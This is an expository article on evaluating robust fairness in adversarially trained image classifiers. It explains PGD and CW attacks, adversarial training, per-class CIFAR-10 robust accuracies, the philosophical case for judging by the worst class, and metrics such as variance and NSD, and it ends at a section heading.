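# Worst-class robustness as a fairness measure for adversarially robust classifiers, and its evaluation with FGSM and AutoAttack

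## Attacks, robust training and accuracy by class

An adversarially robust classifier is a machine-learning model trained to classify inputs correctly even when someone has altered them slightly to cause a mistake. In most research, it is a neural network that sorts images. The training protects some classes of image, such as cars, much better than others, such as cats, and researchers call the evenness of that protection robust fairness. The usual measure is worst-class robust accuracy. To compute it, researchers attack the test images, measure the share of each class that the network still classifies correctly, and report the lowest share. They use this number to compare methods meant to make training fairer. It depends on the attack as well as the network, so a reported gain may come from a better network or only from a weak attack.

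### From logits to a wrong answer

A network with ten classes produces ten raw scores, called logits, for each image and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If a picture of a cat has logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship, and we ignore the other seven classes, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Training needs a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the network is. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, which in this example is −ln 0.72, or 0.33.

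Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to increase it. If a faint change to the pixels moves the three logits to 3.2, 3.6 and 0, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.39, the loss rises to 0.93, and the prediction becomes "dog". The altered image is an adversarial example, a term that *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced for images misclassified after an imperceptible change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks, which lets thousands of tiny pixel changes push a score in the same direction and add up.

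### What the attacker may do

Any claim of robustness assumes a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Work on robust fairness normally assumes the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients through it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) defended this assumption as conservative but realistic, because an attacker without access to the parameters can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the altered images against the original network.

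The limit on the change is usually an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the largest change to any single value in the image but not how many values change. If δ is the change, the condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Most of this research uses CIFAR images, which are small photographs, and for these ε is usually 8/255. The denominator is 255 because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which researchers divide by 255 before feeding the image to a network. An attacker can therefore change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, or from 0.439 to 0.502 after the division. A red value of 3 can only end up between 0 and 11, since no colour value goes below zero. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8 or ε = 0.031.

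In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use a budget of 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets. They explain that researchers choose such budgets so that the image's true class stays the same. They also consider this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. A network that withstands every change within this budget may still fail on a rotated or recoloured picture.

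### Robust accuracy, and why an attack gives only a ceiling

Within a threat model, robust accuracy has an exact definition. Write C(x) for the class that the network assigns to image x. For n test images xᵢ with true classes yᵢ,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i such that C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Checking every image the attacker could produce is infeasible. Even if the attacker may use only whole-number colour values, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 settings, so there are as many as 17³⁰⁷² candidate images around one test picture, a number with 3,780 digits. No general shortcut is known. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so known exact methods can become impractically slow as the problem grows.

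Evaluators therefore run an attack, a search procedure that returns one candidate δ for each image, and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Suppose the attack defeats 5,000 of 10,000 test images. For each of these, it has found an altered version that the network misclassifies, which proves that the network is not robust on that image. The other 5,000 may have no harmful δ, or the search may have missed it. True robust accuracy on this test set is at most 50%, and running another attack on the remaining images can lower this upper bound but not raise it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes robustness as a "negative goal" because a defence is truly effective only if no attack can get past it.

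The same argument applies to single classes. Per-class robust accuracy is robust accuracy computed on the test images of one true class, and each class's score under an attack is an upper bound on its true value. The lowest of these scores is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-class robust accuracy, even if the attack misidentifies the weakest class. These bounds do not establish which of two networks has the higher true worst-class accuracy. If one network scores 30% on its worst class and another 25%, the first may still have the lower true value, because its score may be a much larger overestimate.

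Certification methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues exclude them from their benchmark because the bounds are often far below the true value, especially for networks trained without certification. *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a certified evaluation of each class that uses no attacks, but papers on fairer training generally report attack-based figures.

### PGD and CW

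The standard iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the image, usually with a little random noise added, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which the loss rises. It then moves every value up or down by a small fixed amount α, according to the sign of the gradient, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and repeats:

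xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, θ the network's parameters, and Π the pulling-back step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued for PGD as the default attack. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Measured accuracy also fell as the attack took more steps. The same CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

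The other usual attack, CW, is named after Carlini and Wagner, whose original attacks looked for the smallest change that causes an error. In the robust-fairness papers, "CW" or "CW∞" means a search within the fixed budget, much like PGD, that replaces the cross-entropy loss with the highest wrong logit minus the true one. For the cat picture above, this difference rises from 3 − 4 = −1 to 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4, and the prediction flips when it passes zero. Neither attack is always stronger. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 46.8% under a 30-step CW attack, a point above its 20-step PGD figure, whereas *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists a model at 58.46% under PGD and 56.53% under CW.

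A CW score is hard to interpret without its loss, step count and budget. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) report that one CIFAR-10 network has 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 81.24% under an attack they call C&W, with the same budget of 0.031. The second figure is therefore a very loose upper bound on that network's robust accuracy.

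### Training against attacks

Ordinary training gives no protection worth measuring. In tests by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, classified 94.57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and none after PGD. Adversarial training is the standard remedy, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

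minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of ( the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the trainer the outer minimization. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each image against the current network (Mądry and colleagues used seven on CIFAR-10), then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the network learns to resist the changes that PGD finds. The procedure is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 under PGD from 0% to 49.34%, but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 94.57% to 84.03%.

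TRADES, a popular variant by Zhang and colleagues, splits robust error into natural error (mistakes on unaltered images) and boundary error (images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes). Its loss has one term for accuracy on unaltered images and another, weighted by 1/λ, that penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its attacked copy. Raising this weight from 1 to 5 increased a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.68% to 50.64% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 87.01% to 81.72%.

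Both methods minimise the average loss over all training images, without distinguishing between classes. A network can therefore lower this average by becoming even more robust on images of cars while images of cats remain vulnerable to attack.

### The datasets and the remedies

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets of small labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) with 1,000 test images each. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 100 test images each, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes with 50 images each in the part that researchers normally use for testing. One image therefore changes its class's accuracy by 0.1, 1 or 2 percentage points, respectively. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) stress that gaps between classes appear even though every class in a dataset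 has the same number of training images. A shortage of examples, the usual reason for low accuracy in a class, therefore cannot explain the gaps.

The simplest way to even out accuracy across classes is to give weak classes a larger weight in the loss. Benz and colleagues adopted this idea from work on rare classes, and *WAT* (2023) uses it to train for the worst class. Other methods give each class its own perturbation budget during training but keep the same budget for all classes at test time. The analysis in *DAFA* (2024) supports a larger training budget for the harder class. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combines class weights with class budgets in a method called Fair Robust Learning (FRL).

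Zhao and colleagues change the target labels instead. A normal label puts probability 1 on the true class, and a soft label spreads some of it over the others. In one experiment, they gave the true class 0.95 for images of hard classes and 0.65 for images of easy ones, so that the hard classes had more influence on training. Their full method does this inside robustness distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the output probabilities of a larger robust "teacher". *FERD* (2025) also uses distillation, but it replaces the original training data with synthetic images it generates, with more of them from the classes with poor robustness.

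The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Zhao and colleagues, which received none of these class-by-class remedies, shows the problem they address. Under PGD it classified 4,934 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, or 49.34%, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. In the worst of the ten classes, it classified only 210 of 1,000 images correctly, or 21%. Its accuracy across the other nine classes was 52.5% (4,724 of 9,000), so the weak class lowered the average by only about three points. Even if the network had misclassified every image in that class, the average would still have been 47.24%. A network with 49% accuracy in every class would have almost the same average but would classify more than twice as many of the weak class's images correctly.

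## Why the worst-protected class is used as a fairness measure

### The studies that found the gap

Until 2020, papers on adversarial training compared networks mainly by their average robust accuracy. In October of that year, two groups each published a breakdown by class. Benz and colleagues wrote theirs for a workshop on pre-registration, so they fixed their questions and planned their main experiments after only a preliminary test on CIFAR-10. They first asked whether different networks have the same weak classes. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average, and they compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern. Every pair of network designs they trained on CIFAR-10 scored above 0.93. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay altered the pattern even less, with similarities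 above 0.97.

Those comparisons used ordinary networks and unaltered images. Adversarial training left the pattern much the same but widened the gaps between classes. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-56 was about 9 points less accurate on its worst class than on average. For an adversarially trained one, the difference was about 30 points on unaltered images and more than 30 under attack.

Xu and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, both ways on CIFAR-10 and attacked both models with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table shows the accuracy for each class, in per cent, calculated from their error rates.

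| Class | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 96.0 | 88.3 | 55.1 |
| Automobile | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | 31.6 |
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 25.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | 48.5 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 53.0 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
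| Truck | 95.7 | 90.5 | 57.7 |

Similar unevenness between classes appeared in a larger network, on the SVHN dataset of house numbers, under a different limit on the attacker, and with randomized smoothing, a certified defence. The class with the lowest accuracy can change under attack. The larger network was least accurate on dogs without an attack (73.8%) and on cats under attack (22.8%).

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, ran five attacks on each of four robust CIFAR-10 networks. Cars had the highest accuracy and cats the lowest in all twenty combinations. However, the TRADES network under CW scored 38.5% on cats and 39.0% on birds, a difference of only one image, since that test used 200 images per class.

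By 2023, the gap in robust accuracy between classes was the starting point for new training methods. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an average robust accuracy of 51% on CIFAR-10, with 74% in its best class and 23% in its worst. On CIFAR-100, the average was 28%, and the network misclassified every attacked image in at least one class.

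### How much of the gap robust training adds

Tian and colleagues measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes on six datasets, first for an ordinary network on unaltered images and then for an adversarially trained network under attack. The gap grew from 10.8 to 52.8 points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.5 to 37.1 on SVHN. Most of the gap was already present in the ordinary network on CIFAR-100, where it grew from 30 to 44 points, and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where it grew from 68 to 78.

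This comparison changes both the training and the test images. Xu and colleagues report figures that separate the two effects. On unaltered images, the gap between cars and cats is 9.5 points after ordinary training and 28.7 after adversarial training, so adversarial training triples the gap even without an attack. PGD then causes errors on another 47.9% of the cat images but only another 28.2% of the car images, which adds 19.7 points and brings the gap to 48.4. More than half of the gap under attack therefore comes from mistakes that the network already makes on unaltered images.

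Whether adversarial training harmed the cat class depends on the starting point. The ordinary network had 0% robust accuracy in every class, so it was perfectly even by that measure. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 17.3 points for cats, the smallest gain of any class, and by 65.7 points for cars. Every class lost accuracy on unaltered images. Cats lost the most, 23.5 points, while cars lost 4.3.

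### A two-class model of the effect

The wider gap might just be a by-product of lower accuracy, since accuracy can differ more between classes when a network makes more mistakes. To test this, Xu and colleagues built a mathematical example in which robust training barely changes average accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Every input in the example is a list of d numbers, and there are two equally common classes. In the compact class, each number follows a normal distribution with mean −η and standard deviation σ. In the wide class, the mean is +η and the standard deviation is Kσ, with K greater than 1. The d positions are interchangeable, so the best linear classifier simply adds up the numbers and predicts the wide class if the total exceeds −b. Minimising the average error gives

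b(η) = dη · (K² + 1)/(K² − 1) − K · √( 4d²η²/(K² − 1)² + dσ² · 2 ln K/(K² − 1) )

Under this rule the wide class has the higher error rate, because its inputs stray further from their centre.

Now let an attacker change each number by up to ε, where ε is smaller than η. The most damaging attack shifts every number by ε towards the other class. For the classifier, this is the same as moving the two centres from ±η to ±(η − ε), so the offset that minimises robust error is b(η − ε). Xu and colleagues prove that b increases with η, so the robust classifier has a smaller b and assigns more inputs to the compact class.

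In the illustration, the ordinary boundary sits closer to the compact class, which leaves more room for the scattered inputs of the wide class. When the attack brings the two centres closer together, a boundary that left this much room would cut into the dense part of the compact class and cause many errors there. Moving the boundary back towards the wide class minimises the average error, but more of the wide class's inputs are then misclassified.

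Xu and colleagues illustrated this with two-dimensional inputs, using η = 2, variances of 2 and 1, and ε = 0.5. With these values, the formula gives b = 0.56 for the ordinary classifier and 0.35 for the robust one. The error rates, in per cent, are as follows.

| Classifier and inputs | Wide class | Compact class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered inputs | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Robust, unaltered inputs | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
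| Ordinary, under attack | 3.74 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Robust, under attack | 4.68 | 3.06 | 3.87 |

On unaltered inputs, the ordinary and robust classifiers have almost the same average error, but the difference between the classes grows from 0.36 points in the ordinary classifier to 0.98 in the robust one. Lower overall accuracy cannot explain that increase. Under attack, training to minimise the average error does lower it, but raises the worst-class error from 4.25% to 4.68%.

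In the example, robust training makes the easy class more accurate on unaltered inputs, whereas the real networks in the CIFAR-10 table lose accuracy on every class. Xu and colleagues therefore add many weak features to the example, each with a mean smaller than ε, so that the attacker can reverse it. An ordinary classifier uses these features but a robust one ignores them, so both classes lose accuracy under robust training, and the wide class loses more.

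### Why some classes are harder

The model assumes that one class is harder than the other, so it can explain how robust training widens the difference but not where the difference comes from. Pethick and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, trained without robust training, with budgets of several sizes and found uneven accuracy across the classes there as well. They concluded that the unevenness "seems to be an inherent feature of the dataset". The zeros that Xu and colleagues found for their ordinary network are compatible with this, since a budget large enough to make the network misclassify every image leaves no difference between classes.

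Benz and colleagues attribute a class's difficulty to the presence of another class that looks like it. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracies in their CIFAR-10 tests, and dogs were misclassified as cats about as often as the reverse. In CIFAR-100, whose classes fall into 20 groups of five related ones, most errors were between classes in the same group. The researchers also trained networks on images built to contain mainly features that survive an attack, or mainly features that do not. Accuracy varied across classes in both cases.

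Tian and colleagues tested the role of similar classes more directly. The attack had made one network misclassify 200 cat images as dogs. They removed all dogs from the training set, retrained the network, and found that 119 of the 200 images were now robust. The other 81 still failed, so the resemblance to dogs explained much of the cats' vulnerability but not all of it.

The strength of the attack used in training also affects the differences in robust accuracy between classes. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks with different perturbation budgets and found that larger budgets widen these differences. Their theory, like that of Xu and colleagues, implies that adversarial training produces larger differences than ordinary training. When Pethick and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 12/255 in both training and testing,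 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 23.5% to 9.3% for the worst class and from 51.4% to 40.5% on average. Because the test budget also changed, these figures do not isolate the effect of training.

Researchers disagree about whether hard classes benefit from weaker or stronger attacks during training. *CFA* (2023) argues from theory and experiments that strong training attacks can harm classes with low accuracy on unaltered images, which would favour weaker attacks on them. But when Xu and colleagues enlarged the training attack budget for the deer class alone, up to 2.5 times, fewer deer images fell to the attack and the error on unaltered deer images did not rise. Both results could be right if the effect depends on how a class's budget compares with those of its neighbouring classes, but neither experiment settles whether it does.

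### The case for judging by the minimum

When accuracy differs between classes, an evaluator needs a rule for judging the classifier from its ten or a hundred class accuracies. The best-known argument for judging by the worst-off comes from political philosophy, in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He argued that they would follow the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcome. A person who has to rely on a classifier without knowing which class their images will belong to is in a loosely similar position.

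The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone with an equal chance of occupying any position in society should prefer the society with the highest average welfare. For classifiers, too, if each class is equally likely to come up, average robustness describes what the user can expect. The argument for using the worst class's robustness instead must then rely on aversion to risk or doubt that the classes are equally likely.

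In machine learning, the doubt about the odds does most of the work. Methods for worst-group optimisation, such as the one that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues proposed in 2019, divide the training data into known groups and give more weight to the groups with high loss. Pethick and colleagues treat each class as a group and combine this with adversarial training:

minimise over θ the maximum over classes y of ( the average over images x of class y of ( the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) )

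They then use the fact that the highest class loss equals the highest loss over all mixtures of classes, because the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst class. Likewise, a network's worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the lowest that any mixture can produce, so it can be used without knowing the mixture in advance. Its average robust accuracy applies when all ten classes are equally common. For the network with 51% average and 23% worst-class robust accuracy, robust accuracy would be about 39% if half of the images came from the worst class and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine.

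An attacker may control that mixture. Benz and colleagues warn that an attacker can concentrate on the vulnerable class, and Pethick and colleagues use a threat model in which the attacker picks the class as well as the perturbation. Against the network just mentioned, an attacker who picks classes at random succeeds 49% of the time, and one who always picks the weakest class succeeds 77% of the time. Pethick and colleagues also point out that, even when nobody chooses the class, a system that reads street signs may be right 99% of the time on average and still never recognise a stop sign.

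The security argument has limits that the papers making it do not discuss. An attacker who can choose the class can often choose the individual image too, and PGD succeeds on some images for every network discussed here. Against that attacker, the relevant accuracy is zero even for the best class. The minimum over classes fits an attacker who can choose the class but not the image. Many attackers cannot choose the class either. Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign must attack stop signs, however robust that class is, so the relevant accuracy is the one for stop signs. The minimum is useful to an evaluator who does not know which class an attacker will target.

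Worst-class robustness also covers only attacks *out of* a class. An attacker who wants a network to label other images as "cat" needs to know how easily images of other classes can be turned into "cat", which the score for real cats doesn't measure. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) connects robust fairness to both the class an image starts from and the class it ends up in. The weakest class also depends on how the image is altered. In tests by Benz and colleagues, it was the cat under adversarial attack but the dog under most natural corruptions, such as frost or pixelation.

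### Objections to the measure

Xu and colleagues took the idea of equal accuracy from research on fairness between groups of people. A CIFAR class is only a kind of answer, so for these datasets "evenness" would describe the measure as well as "fairness" does. But a weak class can have consequences for people, and Benz and colleagues give the example of pedestrians and a self-driving car. In face identification, each class is usually one person, so a difference between classes is a difference in how well the system protects people. Xu and colleagues mention such systems and worry that they might protect ethnic communities unequally.

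A more technical complaint is that the minimum discards nearly all the information in the per-class accuracies. Suppose one network has a robust accuracy of 30% in its weakest class and 31% in each of the other nine, and a second has 29% in its weakest class and 60% in each of the others. The first ranks higher by the minimum, although it classifies 3,090 of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack and the second classifies 5,690. Networks can also tie on the minimum. Pethick and colleagues compared four training methods on CIFAR-100, and three scored 0% in the worst class, with averages between 27.2% and 28.7%.

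The practical answer is to report the average and a less extreme measure alongside the minimum. For the three methods with a score of zero, the mean over the lowest fifth of the classes ranged from 6.3% to 6.9%, which at least allows them to be ranked. Xu and colleagues instead train the network to minimise overall robust error on condition that no class exceeds the average error by more than a set margin, 5 or 7 points in their experiments. Neither approach treats the minimum as a complete assessment of a network, a position that would be hard to defend.

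The gap between classes can shrink simply because the strong classes get worse. This happened when Benz and colleagues gave weak classes more weight during adversarial training. The worst class, cats, went from more than 30 points below the average robust accuracy to about 15 points below. But the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, while cats gained about 7 points. The other nine classes must therefore have lost an average of about 10 points, and their decline accounts for more than half of the reduction in the gap. A workshop paper, *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, describes a "triangular trade-off" because making classes more even reduces both accuracy and robustness. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) also reports that fairness, robustness and accuracy are hard to achieve together.

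This is a stronger argument against measures of spread than against the minimum. An ordinary network under PGD has 0% accuracy in every class, so its variance between classes is zero, the best possible score, while its worst-class robust accuracy is also zero, the worst possible score. The distinction also matters in training. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) recounts that Ma and colleagues responded to the trade-off by adding a penalty on the variance between classes. Training can reduce such a penalty by lowering accuracy on the strong classes, but it can raise the minimum only by improving the weakest class.

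The minimum does not measure how much other classes lose when the worst class improves. A one-point gain for cats counts as progress even if every other class loses ten points. Some methods seem to cause smaller losses. Pethick and colleagues raised the worst CIFAR-10 class by 8.5 points while the average fell by 1.2, and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports large gains for cats and deer with slight losses in some strong classes. Both results come from tests with PGD. The evaluator has to judge whether a gain justifies the losses, and needs the figures for all classes to do so.

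If cats and dogs look alike in a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, perhaps no training method can protect both. Tian and colleagues provide some evidence for such a limit. They used TRADES and reduced the weight of the robustness term for dogs from 6 to 0.5, keeping the weights for the other classes the same. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. The minimum improved at the expense of dogs, and the average for the two classes fell slightly.

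A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the limit depends on image backgrounds as well as on what the animals look like. Tian and colleagues noticed that the cat images on which their network was most robust had white backgrounds, so they gave all 1,000 cat test images a white background and attacked them again. The network classified 403 of them correctly, up from 262, and mistook 136 for dogs, down from 254. Without an attack, the change made little difference (742 correct, up from 710). Because they changed only the cat images, the experiment does not show that white backgrounds are a remedy. The network may have learned to associate white backgrounds with cats, in which case it would do worse on dogs with white backgrounds. The result does mean that part of the network's weakness on cats comes from backgrounds, which better training might correct. No one has established how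 high worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can go, so a low score does not prove that a training method is bad.

The last objection is that classes do not matter equally. Under the minimum, a failure on pedestrians is counted the same as a failure on any other object, and per-class accuracy does not separate harmless confusions from dangerous ones. Benz and colleagues tested the alternative of favouring one important class. They chose cats, the most difficult class, and gave them up to 100 times the normal weight in ordinary training. At the highest weight, accuracy on unaltered cat images rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. At a weight of 50, cat accuracy was 93.1% and overall accuracy was 80.2%.

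When the harm from each kind of error is known, errors should be weighted by it, and an unweighted minimum across classes would be a poor criterion for a real driving system. CIFAR-10 specifies no such harms, so researchers comparing training methods on it have no reason to count frogs for more than trucks, and equal weight is the natural default. It becomes a problem when they present a higher minimum on CIFAR-10 as evidence of safety in an application where some errors do far more harm than others.

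### Classes and demographic groups

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning compares demographic groups, whereas worst-class robust accuracy compares classes. A class is the correct label for an input, and the members of a demographic group usually appear in several classes. For example, a network that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling might, under attack, classify 70% of one group's photographs correctly and 30% of another's, whether or not the person is smiling. If the two groups are equally common in both classes, robust accuracy is 50% for both "smiling" and "not smiling", so worst-class robust accuracy does not reveal the difference between the groups.

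A network can also have a large class gap and no group gap, for example if its robust accuracy in both groups is 80% on smiling faces and 20% on the others. An evaluator who cares about groups therefore needs group labels and has to compute robust accuracy for each group, preferably within each class. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2021) appeared at about the same time as the first class-by-class studies of adversarial training. Xu and colleagues describe it as parallel work that found unequal robustness between classes in many deep-learning tasks but put less emphasis on adversarial training as a cause.

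*To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023), whose title differs by one word from that of Xu and colleagues' paper, studies demographic groups. Using datasets such as Adult, which contains census records, it reports how often a classifier under attack correctly gives a positive or a negative answer, separately for white and black people. It considers both attacks that try to lower accuracy and attacks that target disparate impact, which compares how often each group receives the favourable answer. Papers on class-wise robustness normally consider only attacks on accuracy.

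Robust training can even narrow the gaps between groups while widening the gap between classes. In the experiments of *Fast & Fair* (2024), at least two of three measures of the difference between groups tended to fall under robust training, although very small budgets sometimes increased the differences. At a budget of 0.18, all the differences on the training data were smaller than without robust training, but test accuracy had dropped from about 78% to 73%. At 0.2, the classifier eventually gave nobody a positive answer. Measures that compare rates of positive answers show no difference between groups for such a classifier, because it treats them all identically. Its worst-class accuracy, however, is zero, because it is wrong about every person whose correct answer is positive.

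## Computing and comparing the fairness scores

All the common fairness scores summarise the robust accuracies of the K classes under one attack, written a₁ to a_K, with mean ā. On the CIFAR datasets, where every class has the same number of test images, ā equals the average robust accuracy over all test images. The scores can still rank the same networks in opposite orders, so the choice of score can determine which training method looks fairest.

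### Scores for a single network

The table shows three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Tian and colleagues attacked with PGD. One was trained with standard adversarial training, one with TRADES, and one with MART, a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on images the network misclassifies. The last five rows are calculated from the ten class accuracies. The variance is in squared percentage points, the NSD has no unit, and all other values are percentages.

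| | Standard | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8 | 67.8 | 64.5 |
| Automobile | 71.6 | 80.6 | 78.0 |
| Bird | 39.1 | 37.8 | 45.1 |
| Cat | 25.3 | 29.4 | 35.4 |
| Deer | 36.7 | 40.6 | 37.7 |
| Dog | 38.6 | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| Frog | 57.4 | 59.3 | 65.3 |
| Horse | 59.5 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Ship | 63.1 | 71.8 | 76.3 |
| Truck | 66.8 | 65.6 | 69.5 |
| **Average** | 52.2 | 56.4 | 58.3 |
| **Worst class** | 25.3 | 29.4 | 35.4 |
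| **Best-to-worst gap** | 46.3 | 51.2 | 42.6 |
| **Variance** | 224 | 264 | 235 |
| **NSD** | 0.287 | 0.288 | 0.263 |

Worst-class robust accuracy is the smallest aₖ, here the accuracy on cats. It is the easiest score to interpret because it is a share of images, but it ignores the other nine classes and depends on relatively few test images.

With many classes, worst-class robust accuracy is often close to zero. In *WAT*, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-100 has a worst-class accuracy of 1% under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues therefore follow *CFA* and report worst-10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This score is the average robust accuracy of the lowest-scoring tenth of classes. It covers ten classes on CIFAR-100 and twenty on Tiny-ImageNet, or 1,000 test images in each case. In their AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, TRADES scores 3.2% and their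 own method scores 5.6%.

A worst-10% score of 3.2% may include several classes at zero, and the ten classes it covers can differ between networks. It is never lower than the worst-class score, so the two are not interchangeable. Zhao and colleagues explain which score they use for each dataset, but their tables label both "Worst", which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

The best-to-worst gap is the largest aₖ minus the smallest. It also depends on the best class, which does not make it a better measure. The TRADES network in the table is more accurate than the standard one in eight of the ten classes. It gains 4.1 points on cats but 9 on cars, so its gap is larger. Judging by the gap would mean choosing the standard network, which is worse on cats, on average and in most classes.

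Class-wise variance uses every class:

variance = (1/K) × the sum over k of (aₖ − ā)²

Variance counts a class 20 points above the mean the same as one 20 points below it. The MART network beats the standard one in all ten classes, by 10.1 points on cats, and still has the higher variance. Choosing the standard network for its lower variance would be a case of what philosophers call "levelling down", which means making some people worse off and nobody better off for the sake of equality. The units can also mislead, because Tian and colleagues use squared percentage points while *WAT* uses fractions, so a variance of 224 in the first paper would be 0.0224 in the second.

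The normalised standard deviation divides the typical distance from the mean by the mean itself:

NSD = √variance / ā

The standard network's NSD is 14.98/52.19, or 0.287. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023), the conference version of Zhao and colleagues' paper, recommends the NSD because it improves with both a smaller spread and a higher average. Unlike the variance, the NSD correctly ranks MART ahead of standard training. When computing a standard deviation, PyTorch divides by K − 1 by default, while NumPy divides by K. With ten classes, dividing by K − 1 raises the NSD by about 5%, from 0.287 to 0.303 for the standard network, so small differences in NSD between papers may come only from the software.

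A more serious weakness of the NSD is that it can improve even when average and worst-class robustness both fall. This happened in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, whose method gives each class a temperature, a number that divides the teacher network's logits and so controls how strongly the soft label favours one class. They compared a version that adjusts the temperatures during training with one that fixes them by hand, at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones. Under AutoAttack, the adjusted version had an average accuracy of 50.25% and a worst-class accuracy of 31.0%, while the fixed version had 45.34% and 24.4%. Yet the fixed version's NSD was slightly better, at 0.251 compared with 0.256, because its standard deviation was lower by a slightly larger proportion than its mean.

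NSDs from different datasets are not comparable. Under AutoAttack, the NSD of Zhao and colleagues' method on a ResNet-18 rises from 0.256 on CIFAR-10 to 0.601 on CIFAR-100. Most of the rise comes from the halving of average accuracy, since the standard deviation grows only from 12.9 to 15.3 points. For an ordinary network with 0% accuracy in every class, the NSD is zero divided by zero, and Zhao and colleagues leave the entry blank.

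### One comparison, two winners
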